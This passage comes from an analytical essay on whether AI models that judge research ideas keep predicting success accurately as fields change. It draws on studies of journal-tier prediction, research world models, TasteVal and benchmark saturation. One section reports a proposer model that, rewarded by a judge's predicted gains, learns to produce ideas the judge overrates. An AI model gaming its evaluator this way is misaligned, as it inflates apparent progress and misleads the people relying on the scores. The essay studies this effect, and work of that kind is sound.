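Pairs of one new idea and one old one are a partial exception. For these pairs, the formula needs an extra term for the average advantage of newer ideas, which would shrink if progress in the field slowed. Nearly all the models that Mule and colleagues trained favoured newer ideas on the easiest pairs. One of them sometimes justified its choice by calling an idea "more recent", even though the descriptions contained no dates. A model that favours newer ideas would rank ideas less well after a slowdown, so a shift in the advantage of newer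 ideas would look like a change in a predictor.

Wen and colleagues checked for the same tendency and found that their system was about equally accurate whether the newer or the older idea won. Researchers could in principle use pairs like theirs to track how often new ideas beat established ones, but the new method usually wins in published papers because researchers seldom publish methods that lose. On 35 unpublished ideas, the system's accuracy was 63.6%, compared with 77% on published ones. Published comparisons may be easier to predict, but the small size of the unpublished set and its inclusion of AI-generated ideas could also explain the difference.

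### Predicting where a study will be published

A model that sorts single ideas into categories can be too generous or too strict. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) trained models in eight social sciences to read a short research pitch and predict which of four tiers of journal published the study, from "exceptional" to "limited". They tested the models on articles published after June 2025. The best model for each field had an accuracy between 55.0% (public administration) and 85.5% (psychology), compared with 25% for guessing.

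In management research, a model trained on articles from 2015–2020 got 56 of the 120 test pitches right (46.7%), while the same kind of model trained on recent articles got 70 right (58.3%). If we treat the two results as independent, the difference is about 1.8 standard errors, slightly short of the usual threshold for significance.

The older model also predicted "exceptional" about 50% too often, which would mean about 45 pitches instead of the correct 30. Gong and colleagues conclude that the signal lasted but the "quality bar" drifted, because journals now receive more submissions and accept a smaller share of them. This drift is the closest thing to a location shift in the research on trained judges. It could also be large enough to explain the lower accuracy, because at least 15 of those 45 predictions must be wrong and the older model made only 14 more mistakes than the recent one.

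However, the recent model may have got some of the same pitches wrong, so the two numbers may match for a different reason than the one Gong and colleagues give. The older training set was also a quarter smaller, with 3,368 articles instead of 4,479. If it contained a larger share of articles from top journals, the model trained on it would predict "exceptional" more often even if standards hadn't changed. Or topics that used to be rare and impressive may have become common, which would be a change in a predictor.

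Gong and colleagues could help separate these explanations by adjusting the older model's cut-offs until it put 30 pitches in each tier, then measuring its accuracy again. If most of the gap closed, the main problem would have been that the model scored pitches too high or too low overall. If the gap remained, the model would be ranking the pitches less well.

Even then, the test couldn't show how the real chance of reaching a top journal had changed, because Gong and colleagues chose equal numbers of articles from each tier. A journal's tier is also only a rough guide to whether an idea succeeded.

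### Predicting the size of a result

When a judge predicts amounts, researchers can check the level of its predictions as well as their ranking. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of judge, a "research world model" that predicts the result of a particular change to an AI experiment, such as a different learning rate. They collected 2,653 results from nine experimental settings.

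In one test, Claude Opus 5 received the records of 244 experiments from four settings and had to predict the effects of 71 changes in a fifth. All five settings involve training small language models. The gain from a change is the improvement in bits per byte, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The table shows the average absolute error in thousandths of a bit per byte, and the rank correlation, which is 1 if the predicted order is perfect and 0 if it is unrelated to the real one.

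| Setting to predict | Error without records | Error with records | Rank correlation without records | Rank correlation with records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo3-100M | 11.1 | 9.3 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| OLMo3-190M | 7.9 | 8.6 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3 | 9.2 | 7.8 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| Marin | 9.4 | 8.2 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Nanochat | 27.9 | 27.0 | 0.57 | 0.71 |

Records from other settings improved the ranking in all five cases, but they didn't always make the predicted sizes more accurate. The error grew in OLMo3-190M and hardly changed in Nanochat, even though Nanochat's ranking improved more than most. With the records, the Nanochat predictions were about three times as far off as the others but ranked the changes better than the Marin predictions did.

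We would see this if knowledge about which changes are better carries over to a new setting more easily than knowledge about how much they help. But a large absolute error can come from predictions that are consistently too high or from predictions that are spread too widely. Knowing the bias would let us tell these two causes apart.

One Nanochat experiment shows that a change's effect depends on the starting recipe. Nanochat's standard recipe already uses Muon, a method for adjusting a model's weights during training. Wang and colleagues compared Opus 5's predictions with those of a simple method that averages the results of the most similar past experiments. Switching to something like Muon had usually helped in other settings, so the simple method predicted that a variant of Muon would improve the result by 0.018 bits per byte. The variant made it worse by 0.036. Opus 5, without seeing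 any records, had predicted that it would be worse by 0.035.

Across all 71 Nanochat changes, the simple method's rank correlation was −0.17, so it ranked them slightly backwards. Its predictors failed because it ignored the recipe that each change would modify. These shifts are between settings, but a similar shift could easily happen over time, since an idea that everyone has adopted no longer improves on standard practice.

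Wang and colleagues also found a case where large errors did little harm. In a setting about running a language model faster, Opus 5 had records from the same setting, and its predictions were off by 1.3 tokens per second on average, compared with 13.2 for the simple method. But when each had to pick the best 3 of 16 changes, the simple method did slightly better. Its picks fell short of the best available change by 1.6 tokens per second on average, compared with 2.5 for Opus 5.

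In *TasteVal*, a test of how well AI systems design experiments, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments. They scaled each error by the typical change between earlier scores in the same series of experiments. Predicting that each score will equal the previous one gives an average error of 0.608. They reran some of the experiments and estimated that random variation alone causes an error of at least 0.211. The best models' average error is about halfway between these two figures.

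The models had access to the scores of earlier experiments in the series, so they always had a recent figure to start from. Their predictions therefore resemble the economic forecasts that start from the latest value and recover quickly after a shift, and the results are weak evidence of how a model would perform if its estimate of the normal level were years out of date. Jaffe and Sherburn also measure only the size of the errors, so we can't separate mistakes about the level from mistakes in ranking. They find that newer models do better than older ones on the same experiments, but they didn't test any model on experiments from later and later periods.

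### When people or models write proposals to suit the judge

A judge can also fail because the proposals it sees have changed. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to propose improvements to others. Running every proposal would have taken too much compute, so they used a research world model to predict each proposal's gain and rewarded the proposer for high predicted gains.

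They split the proposer's real performance into two parts:

average real gain = average predicted gain + average prediction error

The last term is the bias from Clements and Hendry's algebra. During training, the proposer learns to produce ideas that the judge rates highly, including ideas that the judge overrates. The average predicted gain can then rise even if the average real gain doesn't.

Lin and colleagues report that a judge with a fixed set of records overestimated proposals more and more and eventually performed worse than random. Regularly running some of the highest-rated proposals and giving the judge the outcomes reduced the overestimation and largely preserved the ranking.

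In this case, both the level and the ranking went wrong, even though only the mix of proposals had changed and any given proposal had the same effect as before. The shift happened during training, so it is a poor guide to how fast a judge becomes less accurate over several years. But scientists who learn what a funder's model scores highly could have a similar effect.

### Evidence that payoffs move

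The same two projects give some idea of how much success rates can change when the source of the ideas changes. In Lin and colleagues' experiments on one broad type of language model, 70% of the original proposer's ideas made the model worse, compared with 39% after the proposer was trained. The odds that a proposal did no harm rose by a factor of about 3.7.

Jaffe and Sherburn gave each AI system 40 hours of computing time per task. After the first 30 hours, 21% of GPT-5's attempts found an improvement, compared with 43% for the newer Fable 5.1. A judge trained on GPT-5's experiments could therefore learn a base success rate that is much too low for Fable 5.1's. It might avoid part of this error if its predictors captured the higher quality of the newer system's proposals.

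Payoffs can also shrink because a benchmark is nearly solved. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. According to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), an article by the technology outlet QbitAI, the best AI score was about 5% when the set launched in July 2025. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6%.

The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because in June 2026 Epoch AI replaced the original 50 problems with a corrected set of 43, as it explains in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Still, the most a new idea could add to the best score fell from about 95 percentage points to 2.4, or one problem.

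To see how this would affect a judge, suppose a good idea lets an AI system solve 30% of the problems it used to fail, and an ordinary idea lets it solve 10%. The table shows the gain in percentage points.

| Best score before the idea | Gain from a good idea | Gain from an ordinary idea | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 28.5 | 9.5 | 19.0 |
| 97.6% | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

A judge that kept predicting gains of 28.5 and 9.5 points would still rank the ideas correctly, but its predictions would be 18.5 points too high on average. This bias would account for about 80% of the added squared error. The other 20% would come from a change in slope, because the gap between good and ordinary ideas had also shrunk.

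How much of this counts as a location shift depends on the scale used to measure gains. If the judge predicted the share of remaining failures that an idea removes, the right answers would still be 30% and 10%, so there would be no shift. A judge could convert these shares into gains itself if it knew the current best score, but not if it was trained only on descriptions of ideas and their past gains.

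When a benchmark is solved, researchers usually move to a harder one, and the average gain may rise again. Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks where the best possible score is far above human experts' scores, so gains should take longer to shrink. A funder who follows a field for several years would probably see gains shrink on each benchmark, then jump when researchers switch to the next.

### The missing test

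None of these studies trains a judge on outcomes up to a certain year and then compares its predicted chances of success with the real success rates in later years. That test would need five steps:

1. Collect all the projects started in several research directions, including the failures, and decide in advance what counts as success. For example, a method might have to beat the current standard by a fixed margin within two years.
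2. Train the judge only on outcomes known by the end of year *t*.
3. Have it predict a probability of success for every project started in each of the following years.
4. For each direction and each year, report the calibration intercept, the calibration slope and the AUC.
5. Repeat the whole exercise for several values of *t*, since one period might contain an unusual shift or none.

The separate figures for each direction matter because, as with the northern and southern towns, opposite shifts can cancel in the overall figure.

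Overfitting lowers the calibration slope, as drift does, so researchers should hold back some projects from the training years and compare the judge's slope on those with its slope on later projects. If the slope is 0.8 for both groups, it isn't a sign of drift.

Correcting only the intercept for each direction, as in the transplant study, would then show roughly how much of the added squared error comes from the changed payoff rate and how much from changed predictors. The correction needs real outcomes from the later years, so a funder could not have used it at the time.

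In the illustration with a 20% base payoff rate and one feature, the test would need nearly 800 finished projects in each direction to detect a fall in the calibration slope from 1 to 0.7. With 200 projects in a direction, the intercept would have a standard error of about 0.2, and the slope's would be about 0.3, too large to detect that fall.

Language models are also harder to test, because they may already have read about the outcomes they are supposed to predict. A test that starts in 2020 needs a model whose knowledge ends in 2020, and such models are much weaker than current ones. Wen and colleagues' experience with GPT-3.5-turbo suggests that a weak result from an old model would be hard to interpret. Researchers could instead use a simpler statistical model with a fixed list of features, but its predictors might not hold up over time the same way as a language model's.

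Some existing projects could run part of this test with small changes. Tong and colleagues could ask for the probability that a paper receives at least 20 citations in its first year, so that old and new papers have the same follow-up period. Gong and colleagues could test their older model on articles in the proportions in which journals publish them, although the test would still leave out rejected articles.

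The fastest version would probably use AI experiments like Wang and colleagues', because the results arrive within hours or days and the records include failures. Researchers could take the standard training recipe from each of the past several years, apply the same list of changes to each, and count how many help. A judge trained on results from the older recipes would then predict the results for the newer ones. The list would have to include ideas that were new at each date. Otherwise, the success rate would fall simply because later recipes already contain the best changes.
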